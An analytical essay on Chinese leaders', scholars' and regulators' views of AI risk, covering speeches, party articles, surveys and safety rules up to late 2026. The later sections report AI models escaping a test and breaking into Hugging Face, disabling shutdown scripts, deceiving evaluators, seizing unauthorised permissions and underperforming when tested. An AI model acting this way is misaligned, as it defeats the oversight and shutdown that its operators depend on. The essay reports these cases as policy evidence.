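Persuasion could also backfire, because the argument that superintelligence is dangerous begins with the claim that it would be enormously powerful. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, who is thankful that China does not seem very "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Ball warns that if China became convinced late, "dangerous outcomes are very possible." Cooperation advocates therefore need Beijing to accept the whole argument, including the claim that nobody would be able to control superintelligence, because a leader who believed only that it would be powerful would have a new reason to race.

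### AGI without superintelligence

On an intermediate reading, many Chinese labs may take AGI seriously as a goal but give little thought to superintelligence.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses. Transformer also found less agreement in China than in Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Several prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Graham Webster of Stanford says Chinese discussion contains little of the American "heroic narrative" of a single lab crossing into a new era.

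If this reading is right, Chinese labs could race hard towards AGI and sincerely support ordinary safety work, without seeing why anyone would want to stop. Talks with them on testing methods or agent behaviour might go well, but a proposal to halt before superintelligence would puzzle them.

Alibaba and Z.AI don't fit this reading well. Alibaba has named superintelligence as an aim, and Z.AI is pursuing AI that improves itself, which is how people usually expect superintelligence to arrive. The reading may describe the typical Chinese lab of 2024 better than the leading ones of late 2026. It also doesn't cover the leadership. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* sensibly treats policymakers, labs and investors separately, since a founder's ambitions are weak evidence of what the Politburo believes.

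### What students at two elite universities think

Cooperation advocates can also cite a survey of students who may one day help run the country. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports 1,028 valid responses collected in April 2024, split almost evenly between Tsinghua and Peking universities. Corvino and Li recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each a random sum of up to 20 yuan.

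In the survey, 60.7 percent of students disagreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", about 26 percent agreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. This is slightly weaker evidence that students thought cooperation would make AI safe than it looks, because those who thought AI would be unsafe even with cooperation should also have disagreed.

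Only about 17 percent of the same students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, although half expected it to become more intelligent than people. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Forty-three percent opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems and 35 percent supported one, whereas American polls had found majorities in favour. The students seem to have wanted cooperation without being especially afraid, which makes modest agreements more plausible but weakens the strong claim.

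The survey shows very little about China's leaders. Corvino and Li warn that they cannot extrapolate from two elite universities even to the Chinese public. They also single out the cooperation question as politically sensitive, because the popular answer matched the government's preference and respondents had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Some students may have given the official line. The survey is also more than two years old, and predates the Third Plenum and the AI agents of 2026. Corvino and Li, citing a 2023 Concordia AI report, say China's position on AI risk looked less clear than those of other major players, and suggest that low concern in China might help explain why. That is possible, but the party does not base its AI policy on students' opinions, and Xi's own warnings have since become more explicit than most of the students' answers.

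## What party leaders have said, from the 2024 Third Plenum to November 2026

Between July 2024 and November 2026, the Communist Party's published language on AI risk went from one clause about oversight to a warning that AI could threaten human survival. That contrast exaggerates how far the leaders moved, because the warning carried less authority than the clause. The Central Committee adopted the clause, while the warning appeared in the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, apparently without Xi's name on it.

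### One clause in the Third Plenum Decision

The Central Committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 and adopted a long Decision on economic and social policy. The official English version called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The Beijing safety group Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China* (2025) that official translators had used "security" in some earlier documents. Both words translate the Chinese *anquan*, so the change shows how the party wanted foreigners to read the clause, but little about what the Committee's members thought they were approving.

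The Committee placed the clause in the Decision's national security section, near biosecurity and natural disasters and in the same sentence as cybersecurity. Sheehan's view that the drafters had large-scale dangers in mind depends heavily on this placement. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, also thought the clause showed AI safety moving rapidly up the party's agenda. The group traced the idea of an oversight system to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

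A hawk can accept all of this and still consider the clause weak evidence. The Chinese state closely regulates the other things in that passage, such as medicines and computer networks, and does not want to stop developing any of them. Including AI in the list makes it a public hazard for officials to manage, and they can do that while China builds it as fast as possible.

Readers can check what the drafters meant against the party's own study guide, *100 Questions*. The party issues such guides so that officials everywhere interpret a decision the same way. According to Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, the compilers worked at two publishing houses, one under the party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. The guide therefore has less authority than the Decision but much more than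 a newspaper commentary.

According to Concordia AI, the compilers wrote in their discussion of AI that development must not sacrifice safety, and they urged forward-looking prevention. *The Economist* reported in 2024 that they also described AI as bearing on the fate of all mankind. That phrase closely follows the opening of Xi's 2023 initiative, so the compilers may have used it more to honor Xi than to express a considered judgment about extinction. The line about sacrificing safety is better evidence of their views, because it is hard to reconcile with the old party phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. It suggests that they wanted safety to constrain development at least some of the time. It doesn't show which dangers they wanted to avoid, since an official worried only about deepfakes could have written the same line.

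The guide also shows what its compilers meant by "controllable". Its answer on supply chains praises progress in "the independent controllability, security, and reliability of the industrial system", referring to chips, machine tools and software that a foreign government could cut off. Almost the same three words became the party's standard formula for AI.

### Ding Xuexiang's grey rhino

On 21 January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", in the translation MIRI quotes. A grey rhino is a large danger that people can see coming and ignore. Ding was therefore treating the danger as likely, which the Central Committee had not done six months earlier. Concordia AI reports that he compared safety measures to the brakes on a car and wanted the world to learn from the United Nations'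 governance of nuclear security and biosafety.

Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group, so only Xi's own statements clearly outrank his speeches. Cooperation advocates can point to his comparisons with nuclear and biological dangers, which a politician thinking mainly of biased algorithms or lost jobs would have had little reason to make.

But Ding blamed the danger on competition and did not say what harm the rhino would cause. Complaining to a foreign audience about competition in AI is also a way of complaining about American chip controls. He wanted rules made under the UN, where China has many partners and the United States cannot easily dictate terms. His remark about brakes doesn't settle the matter either, since good brakes let a driver go fast. A trailing power with no fear of catastrophe would have had good reasons to give much the same speech,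 so its likelihood ratio is probably not far above one.

### The Politburo studies AI, April 2025

Three months later, on 25 April, the Politburo held a study session on developing and regulating AI. In these sessions, an expert lectures and then Xi speaks. The readout is better evidence of priorities than Ding's speech, because Xi was telling his own officials what to work on.

Most of the readout concerns development. Xi called for self-reliance and a focus on applications, and admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He wanted a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. He then discussed the use of AI in industry, government support and training talent. A single paragraph on risk comes next, followed by a passage on international cooperation.

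In the paragraph on risk, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities as well as risks never encountered before. He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

Elsewhere in the readout, Xi used "controllable" in the industrial sense, for chips and software that China controls independently (自主可控). In the paragraph on risk, he said that AI itself must be controllable. That requirement is broad enough to cover a model that leaks personal data, one that produces forbidden political content and one that resists its operators, and Xi did not single out the last of these.

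Cooperation advocates can fairly stress Xi's request for emergency response. Governments build such systems for epidemics, floods and industrial accidents, which suggests that he was thinking of sudden, large-scale harm. The hawks' best evidence is the order and proportions of his remarks, which fit leaders who consider AI risky but worry much more about falling behind.

### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

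Xi's speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 carries more authority than any other leadership statement since the plenum. Risk was the second of his four numbered points, after openness and innovation and before cultural diversity and global governance.

Under that second point, according to the Chinese text of the speech, Xi said that AI should become a "trusted tool" of humanity. He called for great attention to its "endogenous and derivative risks", roughly those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use. He then repeated almost word for word the 2025 formula of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also added two aims that were not in the readout, preventing misuse and keeping AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

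"Safe, reliable and controllable" comes later, in a passage on China's domestic policy, where he said that good rules would let AI, a "thousand-*li* horse", run both fast and steadily. (A *li* is about half a kilometre, and the horse is a traditional image of exceptional talent.)

Xi mentioned loss of control only in his closing remarks. In the official English version, which MIRI quotes, the sentence begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must" and lists several steps, the last of which is refining measures "to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence has a different structure. Xi said, roughly, that the faster AI advances, the more accurately its direction must be set, the more precisely regulation must be judged, and the more promptly measures against loss of control must be improved (防范失控的措施越要及时完善).

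In the Chinese wording, which is stronger than the English, Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more urgent safeguards become. A cooperation advocate could reasonably read this as the reasoning behind a safety policy. But Xi took the speed of AI as given and called for safeguards to keep up with it, and he did not call for a slowdown as Amodei has.

Xi did not say who would lose control of what. He probably meant that people could lose control of AI, and not merely that regulators could lose control of an industry, because he had earlier referred to human control. That could still mean anything from a trading program that causes a crash to a system that nobody can shut down.

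### How party writers explained the speech

After an important speech by Xi, party writers spend weeks explaining it, and what they emphasize is a rough guide to what they think the leadership wants stressed. In this case, they at first stressed fairly ordinary risks. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website two days after the speech, gave as examples biased algorithms, data misuse and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already agree with. *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Propaganda Department, took up Xi's "endogenous and derivative risks" in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), citing technology ethics, data security and regulation.

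Xinhua's roundup of reactions, *促进共同繁荣 维护共同安全* (2026), reported the sentence about loss of control. The next speaker, the robot maker Wang Xingxing, responded by praising AI that benefits the whole world. Xinhua also quoted Yi Zeng, the scientist who has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction, but the quote was about how AI can help civilisations understand one another.

The tone on *Qiushi*'s website changed within a week of the speech, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong Yan (2026) explained how a capable system could do great harm without malice, using Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and gave the opposing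 view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Zhong concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

Zhong's title asks who should take the blame, and he mostly blamed the United States, saying its market-led approach paid too little attention to safety. He also thought European regulation was too strict, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was "by no means" the answer to the risk. The accident gave party writers a vivid reason to discuss loss of control, and because it happened at an American company, they had someone convenient to blame. The article supports the cooperation advocates' weaker claim, that events can change Chinese opinion, but it is hard to tell from this case how party writers would treat an accident in a Chinese lab.

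Two articles from just before the speech show how far Zhong had moved from the usual line. In June, the party magazine *Red Flag Manuscript* printed an essay by Yang Jianlei as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang listed panic about machines replacing humans as one of the misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgment. He argued that AI has no consciousness or values of its own and remains a tool of production. On 15 July, two days before Xi called AI a tool, *Qiushi* ran a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("let technology always be humanity's tool").

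Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can still worry about losing control of it, as with a car that has faulty steering. The more distinctive fear in the catastrophic case is that an AI develops its own aims and resists correction, a possibility Yang's account largely excludes.

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* ran an article saying that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations, and that such AI could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

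The Chinese term is 智能爆发. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". "Intelligence explosion" is usually translated as 智能爆炸, so the writer may have meant a surge of progress in general. The translation matters less for the rest of the claim, since conflicting goals and a threat to human survival are alarming however the AI becomes capable.

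The article's authority is harder to judge. Xi's text in the journal that day was a collection of his past remarks on the Asia-Pacific summit (APEC), according to 經濟通's *【聚焦ＡＰＥＣ】《求是》刊習近平歷年APEC峰會有關「攜手共建亞太命運共同體」重要論述* (2026). The AI article therefore appears to carry no more authority than the journal itself. An article signed by a minister would commit the state more than one by a professor. Whoever wrote the AI article, the editors of a journal for party officials judged that those officials could read about AI threatening human survival, which is some evidence of what the leadership now tolerates as orthodox.

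Jacquesthibs notes that some may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it contains no call to slow down. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after it was published, and they discussed AI, so a hawk could see the article as messaging timed for the summit. That explanation is less convincing for a Chinese-language journal aimed at officials than it would be for a speech at Davos. If the timing was deliberate, the editors may have been preparing officials for an agreement, which would slightly support the cooperation advocates' reading.

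If the article had announced a new line, other party writers should have begun to repeat it, but two prominent articles in the following two weeks did not. One was by Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, and appeared on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that Fu warned that technology was advancing faster than institutions and told officials to prepare for the worst. But the AI dangers he described were deepfakes, the manipulation of people's thinking and biased algorithms, much like the social dangers that came first in the state security minister's essay in September. Fu also wanted a national network that uses AI to detect threats.

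The other article, Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), appeared in the *People's Daily* on 1 December. Zhang, who runs a provincial academy of social sciences, based it on Xi's July wording. He listed both malicious misuse and systems going out of control as threats to public safety and ethics, and proposed monitoring, audits and human backup for high-risk systems. He did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival.

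On 1 December, *Qiushi* published a speech on governing the internet that Xi had given to the Politburo a year earlier. As Lianhe Zaobao reported in *习近平：过不了互联网这关就无法长期执政 非危言耸听* (2026), he told his colleagues that a party unable to master the internet could not stay in power for long, and that this was no exaggeration. He mentioned AI mainly as a source of online content that needs labels. The speech predates his July warning and the November article, so it is not a comment on either. But it shows that Xi can be blunt about a danger, and he has not been as blunt about AI.

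Two weeks of silence after the *Qiushi* article is only weak evidence that the leadership disowns it. That is a short time for a new idea to spread through the party press, and the phrase about human control took years to get from an expert committee into Xi's speeches.

### More specific about the danger than about the remedy

Party leaders' language on AI risk has become more specific, though unevenly. Concordia AI reports that Premier Li Qiang called human control of AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, six months before the plenum's vaguer clause. Xi's July 2026 reference to loss of control is probably the most important change, because other officials repeat his words.

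Xi's mention of loss of control is moderately good evidence of what he believes. He could easily have left it out, as he had in the April 2025 readout, and a speech on openness and aid to developing countries did not need it. It is reasonable to conclude that he thinks AI could escape human control in some serious way. It is much less clear whether he thinks AI could kill everyone, since the *Qiushi* article is the only text in the series that raises human survival so directly.

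The texts still support the hawks' reading of how the leadership ranks safety against development. The 2024 study guide gave safety real weight, but Xi put development first in April 2025 and again in July 2026, and he presented safety as what lets the horse run well. The texts also contain very little commitment, and neither Ding nor Xi named a capability that China would forgo or a test result that would make it stop.

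Chinese scientists can go further than party leaders. In early 2026, Yi Zeng told 人民日报 (2026), the party's *People's Daily*, that it would be better to slow down slightly and lay a firm foundation for safety than to lead humanity into a danger it could not recover from. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Party leaders have not publicly adopted his suggestion.

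Wen Gao's position may be closer to the leadership's. He sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, and his 2021 paper called an uncontrolled intelligence explosion inevitably catastrophic. At a Hong Kong forum, he said that development is the main thing and that fear should not lead to curbs on AI progress, according to the Russian news site SIA (*Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*). But he said restrictions should apply to one kind of system, those that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. American negotiators exploring what China might agree to limit could start by asking how Beijing would identify such a system before it was built.

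## Party ideology and the idea of machines beyond control

Xi's speeches leave it unclear how seriously he takes the possibility that AI could escape human control, so hawks and cooperation advocates also argue from the ideology behind the speeches. They draw mainly on four party doctrines, each of which can support either fear of runaway AI or confidence that the party will master it.

### Four doctrines

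"Coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) is the doctrine closest to everyday AI policy. In his 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi asked countries to give the two equal weight. Xinhua added in a July 2026 commentary that the two support each other, and that making AI controllable does not shackle it. An official who accepts this has reason to fear loss of control, since a disaster would also set back development. But the doctrine gives him no rule for cases where the only safe course is to stop.

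Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has summarised Xi's policy as treating innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement" (translated in David Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). A cooperation advocate can stress the baseline requirement, because an AI that nobody can stop would surely fail to meet it. A hawk can answer that the party also considers technological backwardness a danger, so racing the United States can be seen as a security measure.

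The party has a related habit of "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which means planning from the worst case. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) applies it to AI and warns of a "Chernobyl". It proposes safety thresholds, designs that assume the worst case, and backup systems. Weng was a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, so the article is weak evidence of the leadership's views, but it shows that someone can reason from orthodox premises to a fear of catastrophe.

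Xi introduced "holistic national security" (总体国家安全观) in 2014. The concept extends security far beyond the military to fields such as the economy, culture, technology and nuclear hazards, and treats political security, which in practice means the party's rule, as the foundation of the rest. Runaway AI fits easily within this concept, since it could threaten almost every field at once. But the concept also covers many other dangers, most of them more familiar to officials. And an official who puts the party's rule first may fear American-controlled AI as much as AI that no one controls.

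The Marxist account of technology is more optimistic. Marx counted science among the productive forces, the means by which a society produces its wealth, and the party expects history to advance as these forces grow. A draft paper on AI governance by Tsinghua University and Alibaba accordingly calls AI an important engine of "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth led by advanced technology. Wang Weiguang, a senior party philosopher, applied the theory to the control of AI in a 2026 article, translated in Cowhig's *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy* (2026). Wang expects AI to greatly surpass human thought in some respects, but he concludes that because humans were able to create AI, they "will surely also be capable of controlling it". This inference is weak, since people also built the reactor at Chernobyl and lost control of it.

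Writers can also quote Marx on the other side. In the *Communist Manifesto*, he and Engels compared capitalist society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has summoned. Wang Xingfu (2025) borrows another of Marx's images in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, calling AI the "ether" of the age, which determines the value of everything within it. A Marxist therefore has words for people ruled by their own creation. But since Marx and Engels were describing capitalism, a party writer can apply the sorcerer comparison to OpenAI and exempt China, much as Zhong Yan blamed the American market for the Hugging Face attack.

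The party claims to lead everything, a principle it wrote into its constitution in 2017. Officials trained in this principle would probably object strongly to a machine that takes orders from nobody, but they may also find it hard to believe that one could exist.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay of 13 September 2026 shows what a senior official made of these doctrines when he applied them to AI. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator, and Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about AI. Chen listed six risks, which the financial site JRJ gives in his order:

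1. AI affects political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and bot accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare", which threatens the political system and its ideology.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic, and puts critical infrastructure at risk. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. AI helps foreign spies collect secrets, while careless Chinese users send sensitive data to foreign AI products. Outsiders can also take remote control of devices through some open-source agents.
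4. Countries with an advantage in AI use trade blacklists, technology controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. AI disrupts social governance through opaque algorithms, poisoned data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.
6. AI transforms warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of the six is human extinction or an AI that escapes control. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that the essay never mentions extinction. In most of Chen's examples, the danger comes from people, usually foreigners, who use AI against China. The fifth risk comes closest to a failure of the technology itself, but his concerns there were bias, mistrust and outdated laws.

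Chen puts regime security first, which readers have emphasized, but this is weak evidence of what he personally fears most. The doctrine of holistic national security makes political security the foundation, so a minister of state security would be expected to begin there whatever he thought about rogue AI. His omission of loss of control is more informative, because no doctrine kept it off the list and Xi had mentioned it in his speech two months earlier. According to Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), Chen borrowed phrases from that speech. If he thought loss of control was among the gravest dangers, he would probably have included it. Still, the omission may reflect his role as head of an intelligence service, whose job is to look for enemies. TC260, which sets technical standards, discussed self-improving AI at length the next day.

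Chen's remedies support the hawks more clearly than his list of risks does. He put "the party's overall leadership" first, including party control of the internet and data, according to United Daily News' *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026). He also wanted more research on chips and AI software and faster construction of computing networks, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Part of his response to the dangers of AI was therefore to develop more of it at home. A cooperation advocate can point to his call for closer study of risks from emerging technologies, which leaves officials room to add loss of control later.

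Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, drew a stronger conclusion, which World Journal relays from The New York Times. He thinks Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared humanitarian mission, and that Chen was telling foreigners that China would never trade data sovereignty or political security for a safety agreement. Chen's essay supports the point about adversaries well, but "never" overstates the evidence, since Chen also proposed deeper international cooperation, although as the last remedy.

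### The state that can pull the plug

Two weeks after Chen's essay, The New York Times reported that the party might not fear runaway AI because it could "pull the plug", black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. The article, by Lily Kuo, also ran in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Afra Wang, a writer on technology in China and Silicon Valley, said that the authorities could instantly cut off an entire city's electricity or take away people's phones. According to Minval, a news site that summarised the article in Russian, she asked how anyone could persuade a party with that much power over the physical world that something inside a computer was a threat. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish account, adds as precedents that the party had brought the internet under control and had locked down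 whole cities during the pandemic.

Wang's argument is psychologically plausible, because people tend to judge new dangers by the ones they have survived, and China's leaders have survived many by coercion. But she is an outside observer, and her inference about how officials think is much weaker evidence than an official's own statement would be.

The argument is a poor account of the danger itself. Cutting the power works only if officials notice the problem in time, know where the system is running, and can tolerate the outage. Cutting China's power would not stop a system that had copied itself to computers abroad. Chen's second risk, automated attacks on critical infrastructure, could also include attacks on the grid controls the party would need to shut the system down.

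The harm an outage would cause is also growing. Chen wrote that by June 2026 AI products in China had more than 500 million users, and Vesti.bg, relaying Newsweek, describes plans to build AI into the whole of society by 2035. If hospitals, payments and factories come to depend on AI, a general shutdown will itself look more and more like a disaster. The pandemic lockdowns are an awkward precedent for the same reason. They held the virus back for a long time, but they were very damaging, and the government gave them up in December 2022 as a more contagious variant spread.

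Some people in China have evidently considered that AI might escape human control. In July 2026 the business outlet Caixin asked in a headline how AI safety governance could solve the "one-key shutdown" paradox. Vesti.bg reports that in May three government bodies issued a joint policy meant to prevent "operational loss of control" of AI agents. The strong version of Wang's argument, that officials cannot imagine software escaping their control, is therefore probably false. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version, that officials imagine loss of control as an accident the state can end once it decides to.

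### The party's own reason to be afraid

Advocates of cooperation make the opposing argument that a party which tolerates no rival centre of power should fear an AI that nobody can switch off. It should be even more afraid than most governments, because elected leaders expect to lose power one day, while China's leaders treat losing power as the worst thing that could happen to them.

The pull-the-plug argument and the argument from control could both be right, because the first is about whether officials believe an AI could resist them and the second is about how much they would mind if they believed it. If so, Beijing would stay fairly relaxed while its engineers reported that they could always shut their systems down, but might quickly become very frightened if a system survived a serious attempt to shut it down. An incident in a Chinese data centre would then do more to change minds than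 American warnings, which Chinese media often dismiss as "fear marketing" meant to hold Chinese companies back.

Even if the party feared catastrophic AI risk, it might keep building AI under tighter control instead of seeking a joint limit with the United States. Leaders who worry about the loyalty of officials and soldiers would find an AI that reliably obeyed the party very attractive, and they would have to fund serious research on keeping AI under control to get one.

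### Is technology a companion in Chinese culture?

Others say AI doom seems remote in China because of its culture. Liang Fang, who works on AI safety and governance at Concordia AI, told The New York Times that Chinese culture emphasises the "unity of heaven and humanity" (天人合一) and sees people as part of nature. She said that because everything, including AI, comes from nature, technology seems more like a companion than a destructive force. The newspaper also quoted a Chinese blogger who compared Western fears to *Frankenstein* and said that China had no such storytelling tradition.

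Some evidence fits this view, including the Ipsos poll and Corvino and Li's student survey. But people who have watched technology make them richer for forty years would probably give similar answers whatever their philosophy. Jie Cai, until recently an AI safety researcher at Tsinghua, told The New York Times that many people around him ignore the possibility of losing control because they think AI is still at a very early stage. His explanation doesn't rely on ancient thought, and it implies that attitudes will change as the technology improves.

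There is also a good deal of evidence on the other side. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, three of China's best-known figures in AI and its governance, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists. Tsinghua University translated and promoted it. Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) shows that in September 2026 the website of *Guangming Daily*, a state newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report on American researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity. The editors evidently expected Chinese readers to understand this fear, though reporting it does not mean they shared it.

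The blogger is also wrong about the tradition, or at least exaggerates. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, a craftsman presents a lifelike automaton to King Mu of Zhou. It sings and dances, then winks at the king's concubines. The furious king wants to execute the craftsman, who saves himself by taking the machine apart. The story is about an artificial being that misbehaves and a ruler whose first response is to punish the person responsible, though it is far from a story about human extinction.

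Culture may affect which metaphors come naturally to people, but it changes too slowly to explain why official language about losing control of AI has changed within about two years. To show that culture matters for policy, someone would have to compare Chinese attitudes with those of societies that share much of China's culture but differ in politics and in their position in the AI race, such as Taiwan or Singapore.

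### How much ideology can predict

The party's treatment of China's technology companies suggests that doctrine alone is a poor guide to policy. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, days before it was due. The following April they fined its sister company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, and officials spoke of curbing the "disorderly expansion of capital". In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a meeting in Beijing and encouraged them to show their talents. The leader and the four doctrines were the same as in 2020, and the main change was in circumstances, as the economy was weak and technological competition with the United States had intensified.

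Someone who had studied the doctrines in 2020 could have guessed how officials would justify the crackdown and the later reconciliation, but not that either would happen. The same is probably true of AI. Officials could defend a sudden halt to dangerous research as protecting the baseline, or an all-out race as developing the productive forces. In both cases they would say they were coordinating development and security.

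The party's ideology helps predict what it will refuse. The party is very unlikely to let an independent body decide which AI systems China may build, or to give foreign inspectors free access to Chinese data, because either would contradict its claim to lead everything. A pause that the party itself ordered and supervised would be compatible with that claim.

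## Chinese safety rules and company commitments

The party can already stop an AI product, because companies need the internet regulator's approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Officials use this power mainly to police chatbot output. Most of what officials have written about AI escaping control is advice, which companies can legally ignore.

| Instrument | Legal force | When it applies | Main concern |
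|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Mostly before and after a public launch, with some duties during training | Content, discrimination, data |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Guidance | Every stage, including training | Everything from biased data to loss of control |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidelines from three government bodies | Development and use of agents | Agents that misbehave or that attackers hijack |
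| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once finished | Still in drafting | Agent safety |
| Company commitments (December 2024) | Voluntary | No timetable | General safety practice and research |

### Three editions of the framework

All three editions of TC260's framework are guidance, but their account of loss of control has changed considerably. The September 2024 edition said only that nobody could rule out an AI becoming self-aware, seeking power and competing with humans for control, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The 2025 edition kept this scenario and added that, in Mint's translation, AI "may undergo sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that make it possible.

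The drafters also added a principle in 2025, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the regulator's website explained it as guarding against dangers to human survival and development. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the 2025 edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

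In 2026 TC260 began listing several warning signs of escape from human control among the ordinary defects of current AI models, alongside made-up answers, though it still describes the escape itself as a future possibility. It writes that a model trying to finish a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and that a model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real capabilities and refuse its users' instructions.

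TC260 takes its examples from industry reports. They include models that disabled a shutdown script, broke out of a test environment, or noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests less trustworthy. Many Western safety researchers would make the same argument, which is fairly strong evidence that the drafters understand the technical case for worry.

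The drafters are much vaguer about what to do about self-improving AI. In the preface they ask only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) and name no level of capability at which developers should stop. Elsewhere they ask for timely action against risks to national security, the public's legal rights and "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The framework covers so much that a reader could also cite it as proof of concern about cultural diversity or carbon targets, which both appear in the summary in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026).

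Guidance can become binding over time. OhmyNews reports that the framework shapes national standards, which in turn shape the industry rules that companies apply. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the framework, told China's state broadcaster that the system of checks combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, admitted that China still urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails. Without that testing, regulators would have trouble identifying deceptive models and therefore enforcing the passage on them.

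### What companies must do before a launch

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Before launch, the company has to assess its system and register it, and regulators get access to the model to check its performance. Concordia AI says both provincial and national internet authorities must approve, and it compares the process to licensing. The authorities had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024.

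Few countries have a comparable power to hold back a chatbot, but the tests mostly cover risks other than catastrophe. Companies test their models with questions based on a February 2024 TC260 technical document, which covers content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. The measures also set rules for how companies handle and label data during training, and let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. Regulators could learn about a dangerous model through such an inspection, though the measures do not require them to look for one.

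The February 2024 document did mention what it called long-term risks. It advised companies to watch for deception, self-replication, self-modification and help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons (Ng 2024, *AI Policy in China*). But it included no concrete tests for these risks, and the first draft of the national standard based on it, in May 2024, left long-term risks out.

Ng argued that if regulators came to fear that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, they could ask companies to cover that risk in the assessments they already submit. This would probably be easy, and it is one of the better reasons to think Chinese concern could quickly turn into action. A hawk would answer that regulators have had this option since 2023. When the technology analyst Poe Zhao described companies' duties to The Indian Express in September 2026, he mentioned content, user protection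 and labels for AI-generated material, but no tests for weapons or deception.

A more serious gap is that the duties depend on a public launch. A lab that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research has no public service to register. (Publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as a public service either, Zhao said.) AI that helps build better AI would be most useful, and perhaps most dangerous, inside the lab that made it. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged this when it extended its pre-launch safety reviews to large internal deployments of models capable of advanced AI research.

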